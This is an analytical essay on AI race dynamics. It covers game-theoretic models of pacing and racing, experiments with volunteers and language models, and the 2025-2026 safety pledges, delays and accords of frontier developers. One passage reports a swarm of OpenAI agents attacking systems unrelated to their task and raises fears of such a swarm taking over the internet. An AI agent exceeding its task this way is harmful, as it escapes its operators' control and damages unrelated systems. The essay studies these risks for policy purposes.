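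Cooperation on technical safety carries less legal risk. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust action may still deter useful projects such as joint testing and shared research. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that current and former antitrust officials mostly think existing law allows such work. It cites a 2014 policy statement that let companies share technical information about cyberattacks. That precedent could cover sharing information about a newly discovered flaw in a model, but it doesn't settle whether rivals may agree on release dates or the pace of research.

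A proposal by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff has a similar limit. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* describes an exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. This sharing could make safety research more productive, but in Gan's model, developers respond to higher productivity by racing harder, which cancels 26% to 34% of the reduction in risk.

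Many lawyers oppose a broader exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts how the law should treat an agreement to slow the release of new capabilities. Most rejected a formal exemption but thought government guidance would help. One doubted that agencies could weigh safety against lost competition at all, citing the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers*. The engineers had defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures, and the Court rejected that argument.

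Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that combining regulation with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large companies could use the combination to keep others out. A common speed limit would remove the reward for going faster, but it would also make it harder for a smaller developer to overtake the leaders. Gan therefore distinguishes limits on research from agreements about prices or output. Slower research would leave more computing power for customers, but Gan's model doesn't include prices, so it can't show that customers would benefit.

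A speed limit set by law would avoid much of the antitrust problem, because companies would be obeying a statute instead of a private agreement. Legislators would still have to decide whether the same limit should apply to a newcomer with a tenth of the leaders' computing power.

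## Races in which rivals watch each other and can slow down

Developers might not need a law to keep to a common speed limit if they could see each other's progress and hold back for as long as their rivals did. Single-round models can't represent this. Suppose A and B instead play their original game every year, and each stays careful until the other goes fast. A developer that goes fast first gets 85.5 instead of 50 that year, a gain of 35.5. After that both go fast, and it gets 45 a year instead of 50. If it cares about the following eight years as much as the first, it loses 40 points over those years, which is more than it gained.

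This works only if each developer can see what the other is doing. It also assumes that a year of cheating brings no lasting lead, which is doubtful for AI.

### A race against a moving safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two developers that can change speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A developer's capability is its speed added up over time, so a year at full speed adds one unit. A safety threshold represents the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with, and it rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1.

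The risk of disaster depends on the frontier, the capability of the leading developer. There is no risk while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above the threshold there is some risk, which may grow as the frontier moves further past it. Pausing above the threshold doesn't end the risk at once, because existing systems stay dangerous until safety catches up. A disaster permanently ends both developers' profits.

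Each unit of a developer's own capability raises its profit by α, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers that profit by a smaller amount, β. So both earn more if they advance together.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. Racing means going at full speed whatever happens. Pacing depends on where the developers stand:

- If they are level, they go at full speed until they reach the threshold and then rise with it at speed g. If they are slightly above it, they pause until safety catches up. If they are far above it, they race.
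- A developer that is behind goes at full speed until it draws level.
- A developer that is ahead chooses whatever pays best given that its rival is catching up. It may slow down immediately, race for a while first, or never slow down.

Suppose the developers start level at the threshold, and let r be the rate at which they discount future profits. If both pace forever, there is no risk and profits grow at g(α − β), which makes the future worth this many years of current profit:

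1/(r − g(α − β))

If both race and the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ, profits grow faster but may end at any time. The future is then worth:

1/(r + λ − (α − β))

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when:

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the extra profit growth that both developers get from racing. If the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh use the "effective hazard", which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth the same as it is under the rising hazard.

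In one of the paper's examples, rescaled to years, safety advances at half of full speed. A year of full-speed development raises a developer's own profit by about 20% and lowers its rival's by about 10%, and the discount rate is 30% a year. Pacing then beats racing if the effective hazard is at least 5% a year.

### Low, middle and high risk

Two developers can both prefer pacing and still race. Fudenberg and Koh therefore also work out when each strategy is an equilibrium, and find two cut-offs.

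The lower cut-off is again (1 − g)(α − β). Below it, pacing can't last, because either developer can start racing and, whatever its rival does, do at least as well as if both had raced.

The upper cut-off, (1 − g)α, determines whether racing can last. Suppose a leader's rival will race no matter what. While the leader is ahead, it alone sets the frontier, so it can avoid all risk for a time by slowing to the speed of the threshold. Slowing reduces its profit growth by (1 − g)α. The rival's progress doesn't affect the leader's choice because it happens either way. If the hazard is above the cut-off, the leader gains by slowing down for a while, even though its rival keeps racing.

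In the example, the cut-offs are 5% and 10% a year:

| Effective hazard per year | Value if both pace (years of current profit) | Value if both race | Which strategy is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4.00 | 4.35 | Racing |
| 9% | 4.00 | 3.45 | Either |
| 12% | 4.00 | 3.13 | Pacing |

In the middle region, a developer's better choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Suppose the leader is at the threshold, one year of full-speed work ahead, and the hazard is 9%. Racing is worth 3.45 to it. If it slows to the speed of the threshold, its rival draws level after two years. Slowing down is worth 3.70 if the rival then paces too, but only 3.40 if the rival keeps racing.

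The developers could sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either one breaks away. This threat is credible when the hazard never exceeds the upper cut-off, because racing is then the best reply to a rival that races. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, under this condition, the threat sustains pacing if and only if pacing is worth at least as much as racing.

Developers can also reach a point where pausing is no longer worthwhile. With a constant hazard of 9%, two evenly matched developers already above the threshold will pause only if safety can catch up within about 15 months. If it would take longer, they keep racing because they would lose too much growth and face too much danger while waiting.

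Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, since developers give up less growth by keeping to the threshold. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the cut-offs in the example to 2% and 4%. In Gan's model, by contrast, developers race harder when safety research becomes more productive. But even in Fudenberg and Koh's model, if the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with distance, racing can remain an equilibrium when safety advances almost as fast as full-speed development.

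The model counts only the developers' profits, so the outcome they prefer may be far too dangerous for everyone else. With a hazard just under 5% a year, both would rather race, although ten years of racing would carry a 39% chance of disaster. Fudenberg and Koh also find cases in which developers can earn more than they would by pacing if they cooperate by taking turns developing above the threshold, which isn't safe.

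### When a rival can hide its progress

Fudenberg and Koh represent unreleased models with a lag, L, between when a developer builds a capability and when its rival can see it. A developer that secretly races gains (1 − g)L on a rival that is pacing. The rival punishes this by racing too once it finds out, but both have the same top speed, so it never closes the gap.

With the numbers above and a constant hazard, their formula gives the longest lag at which pacing can survive:

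| Hazard per year | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 5.2% | 2 months |
| 6% | 10.5 months |
| 9% | 6 years |
| 10% or more | Pacing can survive any lag |

Secrecy therefore does the most harm when pacing is only slightly better than racing, because a lag of a few months would then wreck an agreement. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that developers could gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for example by having an outside evaluator such as METR work inside the company.

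The model assumes that a capability creates neither profit nor danger until its developer deploys it. This assumption fits a product launch better than an AI that speeds up research inside the company, which could widen the developer's lead or cause an accident before any rival knew the system existed.

A developer that sees its rival clearly may still keep going if it doubts that the rival would ever stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms, each of which can stop but not restart. Stopping ends any further risk from development and leaves the firms with the technology they already have. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither continues past a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and then prefer to stop too.

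If each firm learns too slowly that the other has stopped, there are equilibria in which both continue until disaster strikes. If they learn sooner, they do stop, but each would prefer to stop second, so they can overshoot. The expected overshoot shrinks as detection gets faster.

Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is a type that never stops, in a case where both would be better off stopping immediately. With low trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. With intermediate trust, both outcomes are possible, and better monitoring can at first make things worse. A firm that would quickly learn that its rival had stopped can wait for that news instead of stopping first, and if both firms wait, neither stops. Immediate stopping becomes an equilibrium again only when detection gets faster still.

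### Close races and lopsided ones

Rivals that watch each other also learn who is ahead. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states whose knowledge of a technology grows by chance through three levels. Each state knows its own level and its rival's. In every round it can deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. At the third level the technology is completely safe. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by e, which is less than 1.

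In one of their examples, a laggard that deploys its best version has an 11% chance of causing a disaster on each attempt. If it catches up, it can deploy an equally capable version with only a 1% chance. A laggard that hates losing, and whose inferior technology still has a decent chance of working, will accept the 11% risk, so catching up makes the race safer. If enmity is moderate, or the inferior technology is too weak to win with, the laggard waits. Catching up makes that race more dangerous because it gives the laggard something worth deploying.

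Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the end of a race. Those far behind give up, and those who are level may be unwilling to risk disqualification, but a runner slightly too far back to win fairly has a reason to take a shortcut.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public information, a close race is always more dangerous than a lopsided one, but the runner-up never deploys anything. If a real laggard could deploy its own unsafe system, widening the leader's lead could increase the danger. A government that wants a bigger lead so that it can be careful would have to consider whether the laggard would then give up or risk deploying an unsafe system.

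Safety research can also increase the total risk. When enmity is 0.3 and the most capable version has a 21% chance of causing a disaster, there is an equilibrium in which neither state deploys that version before the technology is fully safe. If researchers reduce the chance to 16%, both states deploy their most capable version at every stage, and the total risk over the race goes up. Further improvements reduce the total risk, since both states are already deploying that version. Stafford and colleagues conclude that it may sometimes be better to share safety findings only when they amount to a large improvement. Lower enmity never raises the risk in their model, so they regard building trust as a better aim than adjusting the gap between rivals.

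States could also trade knowledge for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can be self-enforcing, with both sides keeping to it out of self-interest. But when the rewards of being ahead are high, it can prevent a race only if the gap between the two states is within a certain range.

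### Near and distant finishes

Threats of retaliation lose their force as the end of a race approaches. *To regulate or not* shows this with a population of developers that tend to copy whichever strategy earns the most. Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others are conditionally safe, meaning they start safe and then copy their rival's previous move.

An unsafe developer works s times as fast as a safe one but has a probability p of a setback that costs it everything it has earned. If the finish is near, the final prize matters far more than the income along the way. Two unsafe developers finish s times as fast as two safe ones, but each keeps its winnings only with probability 1 − p. Measured per round, they therefore do worse than two safe developers if (1 − p)s is less than 1, which means:

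p > 1 − 1/s

For safe behaviour to spread, it also has to hold up against unsafe rivals, who beat a safe developer to the entire prize. This requires a higher risk:

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the two boundaries are 33% and 78%. Between them, everyone would be better off if all were safe, but unsafe behaviour takes over. Conditional safety doesn't help in a short race, because by the time a developer copies its rival's unsafe behaviour, it is one round behind and loses the prize. A hidden lead causes the same problem in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

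If the finish is distant, steady income matters more than the final prize, and safe or conditionally safe developers do much better. The conditional strategy has an advantage over unconditional safety when outsiders rarely catch unsafe developers, because retaliation by rivals then partly substitutes for regulation. Developers may even become more cautious than is good for them as a group. This result depends on counting only the developers' own gains and losses, so it offers little guidance about a catastrophe that would harm everyone.

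With more developers, a short race goes wrong over a wider range of risks, because a single unsafe developer can win the prize ahead of all the others. An agreement that worked while transformative AI seemed decades away might therefore fail when every developer thought it was a year away, even if monitoring was as good as before.

### Does a bigger catastrophe deter anyone?

Tan argues that the size of a shared catastrophe makes no difference to a race that is already under way. In the earlier example, where each developer loses 100 in a catastrophe, a developer wants to deploy first once the AI is worth 12.5, even though it expects a net loss from deploying unless the AI is worth at least 37.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If each developer loses 1,000, the lower value stays at 12.5 and the upper value rises to 262.5.

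Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that holds back expects to survive. With the same numbers, a first strike would be worthwhile only if the prize reached 37.5, or 262.5 for the larger catastrophe. A worse catastrophe therefore deters a nuclear attacker, but not an AI developer that expects its rival to deploy anyway. For the same reason, Tan predicts that smaller disasters, or "warning shots", won't slow the race.

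The argument depends largely on that expectation. Suppose the AI is worth 30. A developer that deploys first expects −6, and one that lets its rival deploy first expects −20. If neither deploys, both get 0. Deploying is therefore the better choice only for a developer that thinks its rival is about to deploy. Tan assumes the rival will rush, but two developers that could see each other waiting, and trusted what they saw, would have no reason to enter the suicide region.

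In the moratorium model by Roussel and colleagues, the size of a catastrophe and the winner's advantage, W, both affect the choice. When W = 1, the loser gets nothing, as in a unipolar outcome. Lower values of W represent stakes closer to those of a multipolar outcome.

Suppose one state has a capability lead of 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 that a state gives up by pausing, and technological uncertainty is 0.1. The leader is then happy to pause alongside a pausing rival however mild a catastrophe would be. The other decisions depend on how bad a catastrophe is, measured in multiples of the value of a safe win:

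| Decision | Cost needed if the loser forfeits everything (W = 1) | Cost needed if the loser keeps half (W = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses although the laggard races | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Laggard pauses if the leader pauses | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| Laggard pauses although the leader races | 16.4 | 7.7 |

If the loss from a catastrophe is 2 and the winner takes everything, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion". If the loser keeps half, both pause, which they call "Safe Harmony". They also describe "Preemption", in which both race, and "Trust", in which each pauses only if it expects the other to.

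Sharing the prize can lead two equally capable states to pause even if neither trusts the other to do so. When the catastrophe cost is 5 and W is 1, each state pauses only if it expects the other to pause. When W is 0.5 at the same catastrophe cost, each pauses whatever the other does.

If both states pause in this model, one of them still eventually wins the prize, and does so safely, so a "pause" is closer to an unhurried race than to a ban. The model also shows where trust is necessary but not how inspections would create it.

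### Prisoner's dilemma or coordination problem?

An agreement to slow down needs penalties if the race is a prisoner's dilemma, but not if it is a coordination problem, in which each developer wants to do what its rival does. In a coordination problem, good evidence that the rival is holding back is enough for a developer to hold back too.

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, argues that people too readily assume the first case. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) begins with an ordinary arms race, in which building weapons costs 1 and a player that builds alone takes 10 from the other. The lone builder gets 9 and the other player gets −10. If both build, each gets −1. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

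Grace then supposes that if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that everything is destroyed, a loss of 10 for each player. A player that builds alone now gets −1 on average. If both build, each gets −6, while a player that holds back while the other builds gets −10. Each player therefore wants to do whatever the other does. If destruction were certain, nobody who understood the game would build.

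The boundaries between these cases depend on how bad destruction is and on whether a second builder adds any danger. They can be worked out from the same payoffs:

| Loss from destruction | Does a second builder add its own risk? | Always build if the risk is | Match the rival if the risk is | Never build if the risk is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | Below 45% | 45% to 90% | Above 90% |
| 100 | No | Below 8.2% | 8.2% to 90% | Above 90% |
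| 100 | Yes, independently | Below 8.2% | 8.2% to 8.9% | Above 8.9% |

If a second builder adds no risk, making destruction ten times as bad greatly reduces the temptation to build alone but, as in Tan's model, does not restrain a player whose rival is already building. If each builder adds its own risk, the larger loss restrains that player too, and the range in which trust matters almost disappears. Whether a second developer adds danger is therefore one of the main factors that determine whether a selfish developer should leave the race immediately or cannot leave unless its rival does too.

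Grace also gives an example in which a developer should work only on safety even though its rival works only on speed. An unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and a 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The developer has a 50% chance of winning if it races and no chance if it works only on safety, but half the benefit of its safety work reaches the rival.

If the remaining outcomes are good, that work removes about 7 percentage points of risk. But the rival, which has a 5% chance of spoiling even a safe AI, now wins every time instead of half the time, which adds about 2.5 points. If a tenth of the benefit reached the rival instead of half, safety work would remove only about 1.4 points, and the developer would do better to race. Grace accepts that such models are crude and that plausible changes in the numbers change the answer.

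People often reply that racing makes sense if there is any hope of surviving an unsafe AI and the rival would use its victory badly. Grace doubts that the values of rival countries differ enough to outweigh the danger, but a government that fears conquest may disagree. Developers' private interests can also differ from everyone else's. In a 2023 Time article, Grace pointed out that it may matter little to most people whether Meta beats Microsoft, while researchers and investors who want fame and fortune may care a great deal.

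Developers' hurrying doesn't prove that it benefits them. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) imagines cities racing to drag wooden horses through their own gates. Nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers, but each city fears that an enemy will get the treasure first. A city that sees its neighbours pulling learns what they believe about the horses, but it still doesn't know what is inside its own.

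## How people and companies have behaved in such races

The models assume that a developer weighs its gains and losses correctly. Real people often don't, and companies also have to consider investors, customers and critics. Researchers have tested behaviour with paid volunteers, with language models and in strategy games, and there is also evidence from the companies' own promises, delays and exceptions in 2025 and 2026.

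### Volunteers in a small race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online and asked each to play a company in a technological race. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Players could see each other's earlier choices and positions. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

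Each round also brought a small payment:

| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player plays Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

Only the winner risked losing everything earned in the race. A winner who had played Unsafe in every round faced a 10%, 60% or 90% risk, depending on the pair, and one who had played it in half the rounds faced half that risk.

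These rules recreate the cliff in the single-winner model. Over nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. If one of them plays Unsafe once, that player takes the whole prize. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, a single Unsafe move in nine rounds creates only a 10% risk, so the player can expect about 99 points. If both always play Unsafe, they tie, and each expects 61 points when the maximum risk is 10%, 27 when it is 60% and 7 when it is 90%. The 10% version therefore poses no dilemma, because both players do slightly better by always playing Unsafe than by always playing Safe.

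The main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions, all from the second round onward. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. They expected players facing a 90% maximum risk to choose Unsafe less often than those facing 60%, but both groups chose it 56% of the time. They also expected people who took bigger gambles in a separate task to choose Unsafe more often, but those people didn't. In the version with a 10% maximum risk, which the researchers added after seeing the first results, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

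The finding in the paper's title comes from exploratory analysis done after these tests had failed. The strongest predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. In the fullest version of the analysis, when two players were about level and one had just played Safe, that player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe, enough to raise a 50% chance to 65%.

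The evidence about falling behind is much weaker. In the same version, each extra step of lead cut the odds of playing Unsafe by about a quarter if both players had just played Safe. This effect was significant at the 5% level in only one of the four versions that included position, and in two of the others the estimate had the opposite sign. The full version implies that players who had just chosen Unsafe were slightly more likely to choose it again when they were ahead.

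Players too far behind to win also had a reason to choose Unsafe, since it paid more and only a winner could suffer the setback. A real company in third place would still be at risk, because its own system can go wrong.

The stakes were a few pounds, no bystander could get hurt, and the race took minutes, so I would put little weight on the exact rates. The response to a rival's last move is more believable, because people behave the same way in many repeated games, and the conditional strategies in the formal models work roughly like this too. This response suggests that if one developer visibly rushes, others could rush too, even if they don't especially like risk.

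### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the game to seven language models. The table shows how often five of them and the human players chose Unsafe in the first five rounds:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% |

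GPT-5.4-nano is close to people on this measure, but the averages obscure large differences in how the game was played. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe nearly every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. This is close to the prediction of Fernández Domingos and Han's model, in which players copy whatever strategy earns most and Unsafe play falls from 99% at the lowest risk to 2% at the highest. Among people, it fell only from 64% to 56%.

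Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five players, using two of the models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time as the number of players rose, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither model shows a steady trend, and the comparison can't isolate the effect of adding competitors because the payoffs also change. Players share a benefit of 4 each round in proportion to their speed, and each Safe player loses 1. If everyone chooses Safe, each player's net payoff per round is 1 with two players, 0 with four and −0.2 with five.

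Instructions affected the models' choices far more than competitors did. Describing the company's executive as risk-loving rather than very cautious raised Unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. With no description of the executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in the larger races 20% of the time when leading or tied for the lead and 33% of the time when last. With a risk-loving executive, it chose Unsafe more often when leading or tied (63%) than when last (50%), probably because players who often choose Unsafe tend to end up in front.

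The models may not have understood the game. In a separate check, a small Qwen model correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of questions about how a move changed the race and 17% of those about expected payoffs. Its choices may reflect the wording of the prompt more than any strategy. The study therefore provides very little evidence about how human-run companies make decisions in a race. It would matter more if a developer let a model make such decisions, since a sentence in the model's instructions could outweigh everything about the race.

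### Forty-three strategy games

*Intelligence Rising* is a tabletop game in which teams play the American and Chinese governments and large AI companies, all trying to build what the designers call radically transformative AI. On each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions and what to research, without knowing the other teams' choices. Teams can also keep their moves secret. Each team has its own victory conditions, and it is possible for every team to lose. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

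Several teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time, which the paper calls "winners take all rather than winner takes all". The outcome usually wasn't peaceful. Companies tended to side with their own governments, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the winning bloc from deploying its AI. So even when a race ended with several developers at the frontier, the players could still feel that only one side could survive.

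In the games, companies generally stressed safety when talking to governments and often neglected it internally. Teams did sometimes agree to slow down, usually after a government nationalised a company or partnered with one. Even then, they struggled to trust each other, and deception was common. Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most frequent events, and such theft would undermine any agreement that relied on the leader staying ahead.

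Running the games made the organisers more worried about a war over AI. It also made them more willing to accept China "winning", especially if an agreement guaranteed that Western states would keep their autonomy. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, such a guarantee lowers enmity, because the loser keeps something it values.

The games are useful for finding ways an agreement might break, but not for estimating how likely a break is. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked on AI or were training to. The three people who ran the games had also designed them, and they decided how players' free-form actions turned out and sometimes how safe the final AI was. They filled in a report form for only 17 games, and the paper doesn't count how often each pattern appeared.

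### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Companies have been fairly open about the pressure competitors put on them. The leading developers publish safety frameworks that describe the precautions they will take once a model becomes dangerous enough. In 2025, three of these frameworks included provisions for the possibility that rivals would take fewer precautions.

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. It said "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

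Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 said in a footnote that if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. If it did so, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the danger and press the American government to act. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 also said that the company's precautions might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

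The reasoning works for some dangers. Once one public AI model explains how to make a weapon, a second that does the same adds little risk. Similarly, in Polborn's model, the least restrained developer sets the risk for everyone. The reasoning fails for accidents, because each careless company adds its own risk.

OpenAI has promised to keep its safety standards stricter than its rival's. Two companies that both kept such a promise couldn't cause each other to lower their standards, because they can't both be the stricter one. But a single competitor without the promise could still lead everyone else to lower their standards most of the way to its own level.

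In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy. Version 3.0 separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from stronger measures it recommends for the whole industry. It also dropped an earlier promise to halt training, alone if necessary, when safeguards weren't ready, and moved an exception from a footnote into the structure of the policy.

### From a conditional pledge to a six-week delay

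In June 2026 Anthropic first pledged to slow down, but only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* called this "a pledge that never has to be kept", since at least one rival would always refuse. That month Amodei also published the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which argued for giving governments the power to intervene when companies deploy dangerous systems, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. In September he published a much more urgent essay, titled with a phrase from a July petition, "Pacing the Frontier".

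Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for the change. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He argued that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, but that an extra year or two of study now could greatly reduce the risk.

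The essay proposes three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democracies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which slows development only slightly but makes later promises easier to check. Altman said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk endorsed the call, but added that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public.

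The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI promised four layers of oversight: internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, and Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Gan doesn't expect the accord to slow the race because it doesn't limit how fast companies can develop AI.

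On 30 November Amodei announced restraint that did slow development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping AI development altogether "infeasible and undesirable" but says Anthropic has taken several steps alone. It delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January so that it could protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and related work, with more than 100 others to follow. Smaller-scale research continued, so the actual loss of time is less than six weeks.

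Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model for research on more capable successors if that model advances the frontier. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, to keep people involved as AI takes over more of the work of building AI.

METR estimates that time horizons double every 3.6 months. If progress were smooth at that rate, a 14-day wait would leave the newest model with a time horizon only about 1.1 times that of the best model allowed to do the research. A wait that short is mainly a trial of the procedure. A wait of 60 to 90 days would raise the ratio to about 1.5 to 1.8. Even that would weaken the feedback loop without breaking it, because a model two or three months old could continue the research.

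A few hours later, OpenAI made its own proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*, where Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggest limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. These limits could rise as safeguards improve. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed common limits measured partly by perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts the next token. Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gives the correct token a 25% chance has a perplexity of 4, and raising that chance to 50% lowers the perplexity to 2. The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* reports that Pachocki wants developers to stop at an agreed level until they can monitor their models well enough to continue.

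Altman and Brockman also disclosed that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September for safety and security work, "at a real competitive cost". They complained that they had to make such decisions without knowing what standards other companies followed.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work together, but argued that the measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable. Limiting perplexity would also push developers toward reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error and can make it more useful without improving its predictions. The two companies agreed that there should be a limit but not on what it should apply to. This is a serious obstacle because each would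 prefer a measure that left its own methods unrestricted.

### Can anyone check the delay?

Outsiders cannot confirm that Anthropic ever planned to start in November, as the Tech Trenches article points out, and the company alone will decide when its security is good enough. But the article offers some evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic had already told prospective investors about a delay of "more than a month" in a filing of 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

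That filing listed the delay among the business risks and warned that safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress relative to competitors. Five weeks later Amodei presented the same delay as an example for others to follow, which doesn't contradict the filing. Anthropic's share price rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

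Embedded evaluators, which Fudenberg and Koh also suggest, could eventually settle such questions, at least if they could report what they saw.

### The objection that China would not stop

The usual American argument against a slowdown is that China would carry on and take the lead. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump refused the September proposal, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". At a summit in India earlier in the year, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had rejected global governance of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

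Chinese reactions were just as suspicious. Alberto reports that Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook" and that the state newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Amodei's proposal gave them some reason for suspicion, since it combines talks with China and continued controls on chip exports. Each government could see an offer of restraint as a way for the other side to win.

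The argument is strong against a long American pause with no Chinese counterpart, but much weaker against a short one. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay by all American developers would use up an eighth to a quarter of that lead. The two governments have also cooperated to some extent. Amodei's second essay welcomes a hotline between them for reporting AI incidents, which the White House announced around a Chinese state visit in September.

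### Does restraint protect the companies already in front?

Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can produce a race to the bottom. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that the company asking everyone to slow down was winning at the time and preparing to go public. A leader loses less than its pursuers if everyone stays where they are. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, makes a related complaint, quoted by Freedom Bunker, that regulation only companies with large legal teams can follow would let incumbents write the rules and "close the club behind them".

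Some details of Amodei's plan would favour incumbents, and others would not. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that it would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so a small start-up would be exempt. A waiting period for models that greatly advance capability would also bind the leader first. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for negligence, and an incumbent seeking protection from competition would not obviously choose either. But a challenger would face the full burden of audits, evaluators and waiting periods just as it became a serious competitor.

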